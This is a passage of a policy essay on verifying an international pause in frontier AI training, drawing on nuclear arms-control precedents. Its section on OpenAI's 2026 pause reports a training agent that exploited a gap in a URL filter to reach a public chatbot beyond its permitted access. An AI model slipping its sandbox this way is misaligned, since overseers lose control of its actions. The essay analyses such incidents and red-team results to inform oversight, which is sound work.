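The test has to hold for every way of cheating, because a violator will choose the one that takes longest to detect. Re-running random samples of the work done at a declared data centre could expose a run at the draft treaty's cap within a day, but that is not enough if a hidden data centre could operate undetected for years.

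### What nuclear inspectors aim for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has quantified a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors regularly check these declarations by measuring the material and surveilling the facilities.

The IAEA calls the approximate amount of material needed for one bomb a significant quantity. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency also has timeliness goals for noticing that such an amount is missing:

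- one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor
- three months for the same materials in spent fuel
- one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

These goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, but they don't always pass Nitze's test. The IAEA estimates that converting plutonium metal would take only seven to ten days, so a state could finish well within the month.

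The goals also don't include time to respond to a violation. In 1992, inspectors found that their measurements contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium, and the IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council the next year. A 1994 deal froze the plutonium programme for several years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed time for a response by limiting Iran's centrifuges and uranium, so that it would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb.

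An AI agreement could define a significant quantity of hidden chips. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, an invented figure, and governments need six months to detect a project and stop it. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, about 6,300 H100s could finish the run in that time. Inspectors would therefore need to be able to find any hidden group of that size.

Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as researchers find better methods. An inventory can also reveal stolen plutonium, but not copied model weights, because the original stays in place.

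Even nuclear inspectors may find their job harder as AI advances. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons proliferation*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, models a world in which AI quickly improves the technology that helps states build bombs in secret, while detection improves only in occasional steps. In this model, uncertainty about what inspectors can detect grows, and states may eventually need to control the technology itself as well as detect its use.

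### Why breakout time gets shorter

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do what once took 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table applies this rate to the example above.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed | H100s that could finish in six months | Time for 1,000 H100s |
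|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 6,300 | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2,100 | 13 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 700 | 4 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 235 | 6 weeks |

If governments need six months to find and stop a project with 1,000 chips, they would pass the test for the first year but fail it by the end of the second.

The threefold figure is uncertain because it comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the computation needed halves about every eight months, but could not rule out a halving time as short as five months or as long as 14. Over three years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of between 6 and about 150 across that range. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that most of the measured gains came from methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is still true, a covert project with few chips would benefit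 less than the table suggests. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023, before AI did much AI research.

Sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady progress because they give little warning. Another improvement as large as the transformer, about sevenfold, would cut the 13 months in the table to less than two.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, propose that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. They define a policy's *enforcement breaking point* as the number of FLOP at which the policy stops working. The draft treaty's rule on chips, for example, leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a group can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so the rule breaks down once that is enough to train a dangerous model. If training one initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the requirement falls threefold each year, this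 would happen in roughly five years.

Breakout time can shrink even if methods don't improve, because the stock of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which a leading country and a follower both stop advancing AI capabilities while their computing power keeps growing. A follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. A leader that took eight months to respond to an alarm would be safe at the start but would stop being safe soon after the first year.

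*Agreements Have a Clock* suggests making the response deadline stricter as the pause continues, adding safeguards, or scheduling an earlier restart. A fixed restart date limits the time a cheater can gain to what remains before everyone else resumes. The paper's model covers only cheating by a follower. A leader that cheated would already be at the frontier, so the follower would need to catch it even sooner.

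The case of the Blackwell chips in China shows how slow detection can be without inspectors. Unemployment Labs published its technical evidence on 12 November 2026, up to seven months after the AI models in question were released and longer still after their training began. American officials had made similar allegations earlier without publishing such evidence. A private group working from published weights is a poor guide to what a treaty body could do, but a seven-month delay would already be too long in the second year of that model.

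Spreading a training run over many small sites makes it take longer to detect, though it doesn't make the run faster. Scher and Thiergart expect violators to do this if large runs are illegal, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Stolen weights shorten breakout time because the thief can skip most of the training. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that the files may run to terabytes, but copying them is trivial for someone with unrestricted access. At ten gigabits a second, copying a terabyte takes less than 15 minutes. A thief with 1,000 H100s could then do another 10²³ FLOP of training in little more than a day. Laboratory security is therefore part of verification. AI Frontiers describes fortress-like data centres modelled on the sealed facilities where American defence organisations handle secret material.

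AI that can do AI research may be the hardest kind to contain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that with such AI, breakout times could be very short even with little computing power. States might have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones, but checking that they had done so appears difficult. An operator might prove that it had wiped one computer's memory, but not that it had kept no copy elsewhere.

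Governments can also prepare to respond faster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of states telling each other in advance which steps they would take after a violation, and in what order. They would then have less to debate after an alarm, and the other side would be less likely to mistake a limited response for the start of a war.

### Checking limits on research

A ban on research into better methods would slow the fall in breakout time, but it would be the hardest part of an agreement to verify because ideas leave little trace.

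The alternative to a ban is also unattractive. Scher and colleagues point out that without a ban, the smallest group of chips that inspectors must monitor would shrink by a factor of three each year. A limit of 16 H100s would drop below two after two years and below one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable, and it may not be possible.

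The small number of specialists makes verification easier. David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a very large amount of computing power. Inspectors could interview such people, track their jobs, and place auditors in organisations whose permitted work is close to the banned kind. A secure channel would let honest researchers report accidental discoveries instead of hiding or publishing them.

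Interviews would produce many false accusations. Suppose that ten of 5,000 researchers are secretly doing banned work, and that an interview identifies 90% of liars but also wrongly flags 10% of honest people. Inspectors would flag nine violators and 499 innocent researchers. They could investigate all 508, but that would mean searching the computers and private messages of hundreds of innocent people. Larsen would like to speed up work on reliable lie detectors but acknowledges that they have drawbacks. One is that a government could also use them on dissidents.

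Relying on whistleblowers doesn't require the authorities to watch everyone, but whistleblowers need somewhere safe to go. A researcher in an authoritarian state might risk prison by speaking to foreign inspectors, so a promise of protection would have to include a way out of the country. Money may help too. After the Cold War, the United States and other countries funded a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere.

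Checking the code for declared training runs is less intrusive, but it would reveal a forbidden method only if someone used the method in one of those runs. A careful government would use the method only in secret runs.

Nobody can measure how well a research ban works, because nobody can count the ideas inspectors missed. Resuming scaling on the assumption that the ban had held would therefore be unwise. Governments could instead calculate breakout time as if a violator's methods had improved threefold every year since the hold began, and treat any success of the ban as a margin of safety.

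*AI 2040* proposes making all AI research public, so that a covert project's breakout time would depend almost entirely on how many chips it had hidden.

### Testing the inspectors

Nuclear arms control offers a good precedent for trying out verification before relying on it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but for years they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988, each side took its instruments to the other's test site and measured a nuclear explosion there. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

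IFP recommends steps that would make similar trials possible for AI. A consortium of government and industry would set up hardware for testing verification methods, hold prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Teams could then stage violations, such as a training run disguised as ordinary use, without telling the inspectors when or where. A referee who knew about every staged violation would count how many the inspectors missed and how often they raised a false alarm.

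If inspectors caught all 30 staged violations in a test, the referee could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten violations of the same kind. They would have to catch about 300 without a miss to give the same confidence that they would miss fewer than one in a hundred. That many tests is practical for software that monitors chips, since engineers can run hundreds in a few days.

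Searches for hidden data centres are much more expensive to rehearse. A government might agree to conceal five small sites and give foreign inspectors six months to find them. Even if the inspectors found all five, their true chance of missing a site could still be as high as 45%. Trials can therefore show with some confidence that declared data centres are under control, but governments will have to judge the risk of undeclared ones largely from intelligence and estimates.

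A government that planned to cheat would keep its best methods out of a joint exercise in which teams try to cheat. Independent teams, and prizes large enough to attract talented hackers, would make it more likely that someone else found those methods first.

False alarms can make a sensitive system useless. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. If that rate is typical, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 270,000 false alarms a day. If inspectors could investigate ten a day, each chip would have to average no more than one false alarm every 27 years. Frequent false alarms also help violators hide, because people stop taking alarms seriously.

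How accurate a system must be depends on what it has to verify. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies include an error estimate in the kind of computing reports Lifland recommends. They think basic audits would not withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. Nobody has run such a system, so the 6% figure is a forecast.

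In their example, a company under pacing cuts the share of its computing used for research on more capable AI from 66% to 20%. An error of 6% of the company's computing couldn't hide a change that large. But at a company with 500,000 H100s, it would amount to 30,000 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's training cap in less than ten hours. So the audits Dean and Larsen describe might be good enough for pacing but far too weak for a hold.

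### How long the tools will take

Published estimates of when the tools could be ready range from one year to five.

| Estimate | What would be ready | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | One version of a secure processor beside each AI chip | Less than two years to design and test |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Most other technical methods | Years of research |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Checks on what data centres compute | A few years, and within five, of serious effort |
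| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | Monitoring technology for Plan A | One to two years |

The longer estimate by Harack and colleagues rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that methods improve quickly, and that the agreement covers even secret military uses of AI. Plan A's estimate comes from a scenario in which the American government acts with unusual competence. All the estimates also count from the start of a serious effort, and the pilot projects of late 2026 are still small.

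The time needed to design, test and install verification equipment that two hostile governments both trust will probably be a bigger obstacle than its cost. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the first verification hardware at less than ten billion dollars, with verification adding 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

A hold could begin before verification tools were ready, through the kind of shutdown David (in Somerville) describes. But if governments ignored Lui's warning and funded only checks on running models, they could have a hold that works well but no safe way to end it.

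### Asking for too little or too much

Arms control has examples of both requiring too little verification and insisting on too much. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union built Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program, while belonging to it. In the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests, and both countries went on testing for decades.

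Governments have good reason to err on the side of strict verification when a single hidden project could do irreparable harm. If they resume scaling with weak checks, a violator could gain a decisive lead or build a system that nobody can control, and governments may be unable to correct the mistake. They can later relax a standard that proves too strict.

But waiting for better tools is also risky. If an agreement has an 8–10% chance of failing each year, as the *AI 2040* co-author's estimate implies, it has a 22–27% chance of failing during three more years of waiting. Breakout time may also shrink during those years, so the tools would have to meet a stricter standard than their designers first aimed for. No technology can prove that there are no secret projects anywhere in the world, so a government that insists on such proof is in effect choosing a permanent ban.

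The parties could reduce both risks by agreeing, before the trials begin, on the smallest violation that matters, the time allowed for finding it, and the acceptable rates of missed violations and false alarms. A government eager to resume would then find it harder to excuse poor results, and one opposed to resumption would find it harder to keep raising the standard. The parties would have to recalculate these numbers regularly, using a formula agreed in advance, because a group of chips too small to matter when the hold began could be large enough to matter two years later.

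## Who decides that the conditions are met, and how a state may leave

Even if the parties agree on numerical standards for an acceptable inspection system, someone has to judge whether the inspectors have met them and whether the next generation of AI would be safe. The agreement also has to specify what happens if the parties disagree. If the limits stay in place, a state that opposes resumption can block it by withholding consent, but letting them lapse would allow a state that is eager to resume to get its way by waiting.

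Most proposals for limiting AI have only a few sentences on who decides that the conditions are met and how a state may leave, but Finke (2026) devotes a whole paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, to these questions. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have agreed to cap training computation, while some less advanced states have not joined. The parties would raise the cap when they had met the resumption conditions, which Finke calls relaxation conditions.

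### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them names criteria that would end the treaty once met. Their exit clauses deal mainly with a state that wants to leave while the problem persists. This is unsurprising for nuclear or biological weapons, because the danger has no obvious end, but most proposals to limit AI are meant to be temporary.

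Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN restrictions on arms sales to Iran were to end after five years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The IAEA never reached that conclusion, and the restrictions expired in October 2020. A state may have little reason to meet a condition if it can get the same result by waiting for a date.

### Four tests and seven kinds of condition

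Finke judges possible conditions by four tests:

- *Accuracy*: does the condition show whether the parties have really dealt with the risks? It should do so even if companies try to satisfy it on paper, or opponents of AI try to keep the limits after development has become safe.
- *Verifiability*: can all parties tell when the condition holds?
- *Sovereignty*: how free is each state to act on its own judgement? A state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.
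- *Precedent*: has a similar clause worked before?

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect large economic benefits from AI.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits have no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
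| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | – | – | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some look generous. A condition that no incidents occur gets a high mark for verifiability, but Finke acknowledges that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to prolong the limits could also stage an incident. Above all, a period without incidents under the cap would be weak evidence about the safety of the more capable systems that would follow.

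Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's defences, is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke's examples include a model that withstands determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. In an Anthropic experiment, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none got it to answer every forbidden question. When Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public, several people beat the whole challenge within five days. A government relying on the first trial could have wrongly declared the condition met.

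A global project would let its members balance development against safety without racing one another. But if the agreement could end only once a particular state joined the project, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out.

### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends setting the right level of preparedness later, since nobody can specify it yet. The agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for resuming scaling. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

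Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later with binding limits. Because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would apply limits from the first day and leave only the conditions for raising them until later. The delay would also leave time to see how the limits affected safety research.

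Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions because some governments will be more worried than others, and an organisation acting alone might be too lax or too strict. But the time limit favours the less worried governments. If the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, the agreement ends, so a government that wants to resume can reject both, or threaten to do so to get weaker conditions.

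The end of the agreement might also be abrupt. Finke assumes a cap on computation with no limits on research. If the efficiency of methods kept tripling each year, a training run at the cap after five years would achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could also stockpile chips and plan their largest runs in advance.

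### Who could block or force resumption

The default matters as much as the number of votes, as a comparison of four decision rules shows.

| Rule | If there is no agreement | Who can block resumption | Who can force it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of all parties | Limits stay | Any party | Nobody |
| US–China council | Limits stay | The United States or China | The two together, whatever other parties want |
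| Binding expert panel | The panel's voting rule decides | Enough panel members to defeat a proposal | Enough panel members to pass one |
| Automatic expiry, with unanimous extension | Limits end | Nobody alone | Any party that refuses to extend |

Requiring every party's consent gives the strongest protection against resuming too early, but it could make the limits permanent by accident. NATO has 32 members, so Finke's imagined agreement has at least 33 parties. If each had a 98% chance of consenting and decided independently, the chance that all would consent would be about 51%. A state could also demand an unrelated concession in exchange for its consent. Finke suggests that consent from a chosen group of parties might be enough, though the parties would then have to agree on who belongs to it.

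A council of only the United States and China is easier to convince than a larger one. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it can amend the whole agreement without a vote by the other parties, so the two countries could resume scaling even if every other government objected. If only one of them wanted to resume, it could still withdraw from the agreement.

An expert panel might be less open to bargaining. Finke considers asking such a panel to compare the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years with and without the limits. Governments might reject its answer because they gave more weight to unemployment than to rogue AI, or because they were more or less cautious than the experts. The panel could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a predetermined list of safety problems. Even then, it might divide in the same way as the governments if Washington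 and Beijing each chose half its members.

Critics say the draft by Scher and colleagues has no exit plan. Its defenders answer that the council can change the rules once developers present credible safety cases, and that future officials will know better than anyone today what to demand. Supporters of Plan A reply that a council that approved development this way would be carrying out Plan A. They also argue that a halt slows the research needed for a safety case, because researchers cannot study more capable models. The draft's defenders think a safety team could ask the council for more computing power, and independent researchers could check that the team needed it.

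The draft contains a procedure for ending the halt, though the critics are right that it lacks firm criteria. The council can raise the cap at any time, and it must hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues also describe two final stages, in which the world first solves the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then builds it. But their conditions for moving from one stage to the next are only suggestions, and the council doesn't have to lift the limits when the world has met them. Finke's plan has the opposite weakness, because its limits can end before anyone has met a condition.

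### A company judging its own pause

OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 avoided these disputes because the company made every decision itself. On 20 September, one of its agents was training on a search task with access meant to be limited to a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped this run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out further attack tests. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

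OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Unlike the treaties in Finke's survey, OpenAI had announced a condition for resuming in advance, and the condition was specific enough for engineers to test. But it concerned the security of the training environment, and a well-contained model can still be misaligned. OpenAI also chose the tests, judged the results and lost money every day it waited. It published its account of the new containment, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended.

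During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The paper treats full safety cases as a future goal. OpenAI has also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Until one exists, a rival government has little reason to rely on the company's judgement of itself.

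### How states have left treaties

A state that cannot get the limits lifted may try to leave. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows a party to withdraw only if all the parties consent or the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely change of this kind would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. But the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI agreement now would foresee this one.

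Most arms treaties let a state leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In December 2001, the United States gave the required six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states, which were not parties to it. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and two days later builders began work in Alaska on a site for interceptor missiles.

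The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice. Other governments still dispute whether it left lawfully. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring a state to serve the full notice period each time it gives notice.

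New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. In 2023 Russia instead suspended its participation, although the treaty had no clause for suspension, and so stopped cooperating without formally withdrawing. The two countries had extended the treaty's ten-year term by the maximum five years, and it expired in February 2026.

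The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 guaranteed a longer period of restraint. It would last until at least the end of 1936, and any one country could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, when its navy was already designing the *Yamato*, one of the two heaviest battleships ever built.

Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside state could develop frontier AI, partly because the Washington treaty was relatively successful. But any party could end that treaty after a fixed term, so it is better evidence for a long minimum term than for having no withdrawal clause. Finke's appendix also wrongly places Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period and gives the NPT's notice period incorrectly as six months.

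### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal for an AI agreement, so that a party can leave in time to stay ahead if an outside state obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Using Epoch AI's data, Finke gives 12 months as the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre and about four months as the record for any frontier data centre. Four months would be shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements, at the 28th percentile.

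The record is plausible, since Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days in 2024 to install 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis. But a notice period equal to the fastest construction time doesn't allow for any delay in detecting the work. If a party noticed the construction after two months and then gave notice, the outsider could start training two months before the party was free to respond.

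The figure also depends on the size of the cap. Finke assumes a cap large enough to require a major data centre. At the much lower cap that Scher and colleagues propose, 1,000 H100s could finish a training run in 12 days, and an outsider could house them in an existing building. Four months' notice would then be far too long for a party that wanted to keep up.

The same notice may be far too short if the party leaving wants to race. It would already have data centres full of chips running existing models. With 100,000 H100s, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the invented danger level used earlier, within 12 days of leaving. If the other governments needed six months to respond, four months' notice would let it reach that level about seven weeks before they were ready.

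A single notice period therefore cannot serve both purposes well. The parties could agree to raise the cap together at short notice if they confirmed that an outsider was catching up, but require much longer notice from a party that wanted to withdraw on its own.

Scher and colleagues would have withdrawal take 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It would still face enforcement if it tried to build superintelligence afterwards. These terms would protect the other parties much better, provided the departing state complied. But the United States or China might refuse to give up its data centres and, as a council member, could also veto the council's decisions about its own departure.

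### Restoring limits

If inspectors found a forbidden training run or lost access to a data centre after scaling had resumed, the parties would need a way to restore the old limits quickly. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an emergency change to a threshold lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so a country suspected of cheating could block limits introduced in response to its own conduct.

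The Iran deal addressed this problem by having sanctions return automatically 30 days after a participant complained of serious non-compliance, unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto therefore could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful. An AI agreement could similarly restore the old cap 30 days after a complaint unless both the United States and China voted to keep the higher one.

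The loss of evidence could also be a trigger. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, yet the treaty stayed in force for almost six more years. Under an AI agreement, a data centre could lose its permission for large training runs if inspectors had no access for a set number of days, even without proof that its operator had cheated.

A restored cap would stop further training, but it would not remove the models trained in the meantime. The parties would also have to restrict the use of those models or delete them, and deletion is hard to verify. They would need to agree on these steps before resuming, because a state might be reluctant to give up a model its economy or armed forces had come to depend on.

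Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make restored limits harder to defy. Each side could hold switches that permanently disable the other's chips, chips could need regular licences from several parties, or states could keep their data centres in third countries. Plan A, by Larsen and co-authors, relies on a similar threat of mutual destruction. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centres could encourage a first strike or lead to destruction during a false alarm. A government that expected to lose its chips might also rush to use them.

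This objection applies less to expiring licences, because mistakenly refusing to renew one stops the chips without destroying them. But a party could refuse renewals to extract concessions, so the agreement would need to limit how long a party could refuse without evidence from the inspectors.

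## How one state's refusal can block everyone

A state can undermine an AI agreement by continuing to scale while the others hold, which can end the hold. It can also keep all its promises and still prolong the hold indefinitely by withholding the consent the others need before they may resume.

### Who gains from refusing

Scaling while others hold is most attractive to a state that is behind, because it could catch up with the leaders and then overtake them. A leader might also refuse to stop, to protect its lead.

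A state can undermine a hold without training a frontier model. In a post about countries that stay outside its draft treaty, MIRI points out that these countries could host laboratories and researchers who moved abroad to escape the rules. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a small number of emigrants would matter. Companies in these countries would also avoid the cost of complying, and competitors elsewhere might lobby their own governments not to join. Members would also have to pay to monitor every country outside the treaty, which would be hardest at the start, when few members could share the cost.

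A state can have other reasons to withhold consent to resume. One that is behind may want time to train engineers and build up its industry, as far as the agreement allows, so that it is closer to the leaders when scaling resumes. Other governments may not want scaling to resume at all, because they think the next systems would be too dangerous or would destroy jobs their economies depend on.

A state may also have no objection to resuming but realise that it can bargain with its signature. Russia was in a similar position with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which could take effect only once industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had joined. After the United States decided in 2001 not to ratify, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World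 Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November.

The other parties could reasonably treat forbidden scaling as an emergency. But a government that withholds consent to resume is only using a right the agreement gave it, and it may be the one that has read the safety evidence correctly. Its refusal can also lead another government to scale without consent.

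### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose each state whose consent is required has a 95% chance of giving it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them consent is about 60% with ten states (0.95¹⁰) and about 10% with 44. For 44 states to have an even chance of all agreeing, each would have to be more than 98% likely to consent.

Real governments influence one another. Strong evidence that the next systems were safe would persuade many of them at once, which would make unanimity more likely than this calculation suggests. Bargaining makes it less likely. If a company needs ten adjoining plots of land for a factory, the last owner to sell can demand almost everything the factory is worth to the company, so each owner would like to be last. If every state must consent, each has the same reason to delay its consent.

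### How the test ban got stuck

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has been waiting for the last few ratifications for thirty years.

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the Geneva talks, reports that negotiators paid little attention to the rule for when the treaty would take effect until the final months. Japan would have let it take effect after 30 ratifications and Australia after 60, whichever states they came from. Russia, Britain and China insisted on a stricter rule. They wanted to be sure that the treaty would bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), as well as the five recognised nuclear powers.

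Naming those eight states openly was awkward, partly because Egypt and other Arab states opposed anything that seemed to accept Israel as a nuclear power. The chairman therefore tried a longer list of 37 states that hosted certain monitoring stations, and India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network. The final list contains 44 states that took part in the 1996 conference and had nuclear power or research reactors.

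India argued that a test ban would freeze nuclear weapons development at unequal levels, and demanded that the nuclear powers commit to disarming within ten years. A country behind in AI could make the same complaint about a hold. India also resented being pressured. At a bad-tempered evening meeting in June 1996, the British ambassador reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". President Bill Clinton apparently persuaded the British Prime Minister, John Major, to be more flexible, but the new instructions reached Geneva too late.

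Some of the insistence on a strict rule may have been a bluff. Johnson reports that a former American official recalled a Russian memo suggesting that the five nuclear powers could conclude the treaty among themselves if the talks stalled. If the recollection is accurate, Russia could have accepted a treaty that did not depend on India. The chairman did not know this when he chose the rule.

The conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block the text there. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. The Assembly decides by majority, so India could not block adoption. But the text included the rule for entry into force, so India could still prevent the treaty from taking effect.

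The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring system, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that 35 of the 44 states have ratified. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. In total, 179 states have ratified, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but ratifications by other states cannot replace the nine that are missing.

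In 1999, 48 US senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds needed for approval. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Moscow's stated reason was that the United States had not ratified. If a treaty waits a long time for its last required ratification, states that have already ratified may therefore reverse their decisions.

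Several of the states that have not ratified are also waiting for one another. Johnson's 2013 briefing, *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force*, describes a chain in which China seemed to be waiting for the United States, and India for both. Pakistan had made its ratification depend on India's. Chinese officials said in 2012 that their government had seriously considered ratifying first, but decided against it because the United States might give nothing in return and China would lose its leverage, as they thought Russia had when it ratified in 2000.

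Because 34 senators can block a treaty, a minority in one legislature can hold up three other nuclear powers. But American ratification might also bring in several states. Governments can sometimes avoid deciding who goes first by acting together. Britain and France ratified the test ban on the same day in April 1998, and some of the people Johnson spoke to in India thought India and Pakistan might have to do the same.

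### A treaty that works without being in force

Countries have almost stopped testing nuclear weapons, even though the treaty lacks full legal force. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in September 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

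The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is only partly responsible for the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations began. But China continued until July 1996, when it announced a moratorium as the talks were ending, and no state has tested after signing the treaty.

The monitoring system also works. It monitors the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, and collects radioactive particles and gases. At the end of 2025, 293 of the planned 321 stations were certified. China had another of its stations certified that year, although it still had not ratified the treaty. The system was only about 60% complete when North Korea carried out its first, small test in 2006, yet 20 stations detected the explosion.

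The treaty's uncertain status still weakens the system. Nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 94% a year earlier. The moratorium is also less secure than a binding ban. In October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests. His energy secretary soon denied that any explosions were planned, and the Council on Foreign Relations found in September 2026 that none had followed.

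An AI treaty that got stuck in the same way would probably do much worse. A nuclear explosion sends shock waves across borders, so a state can detect a rival's test from its own territory. A training run produces no such signal, so until inspections began, governments would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies and informants to detect one.

### Entry rules that let a treaty begin

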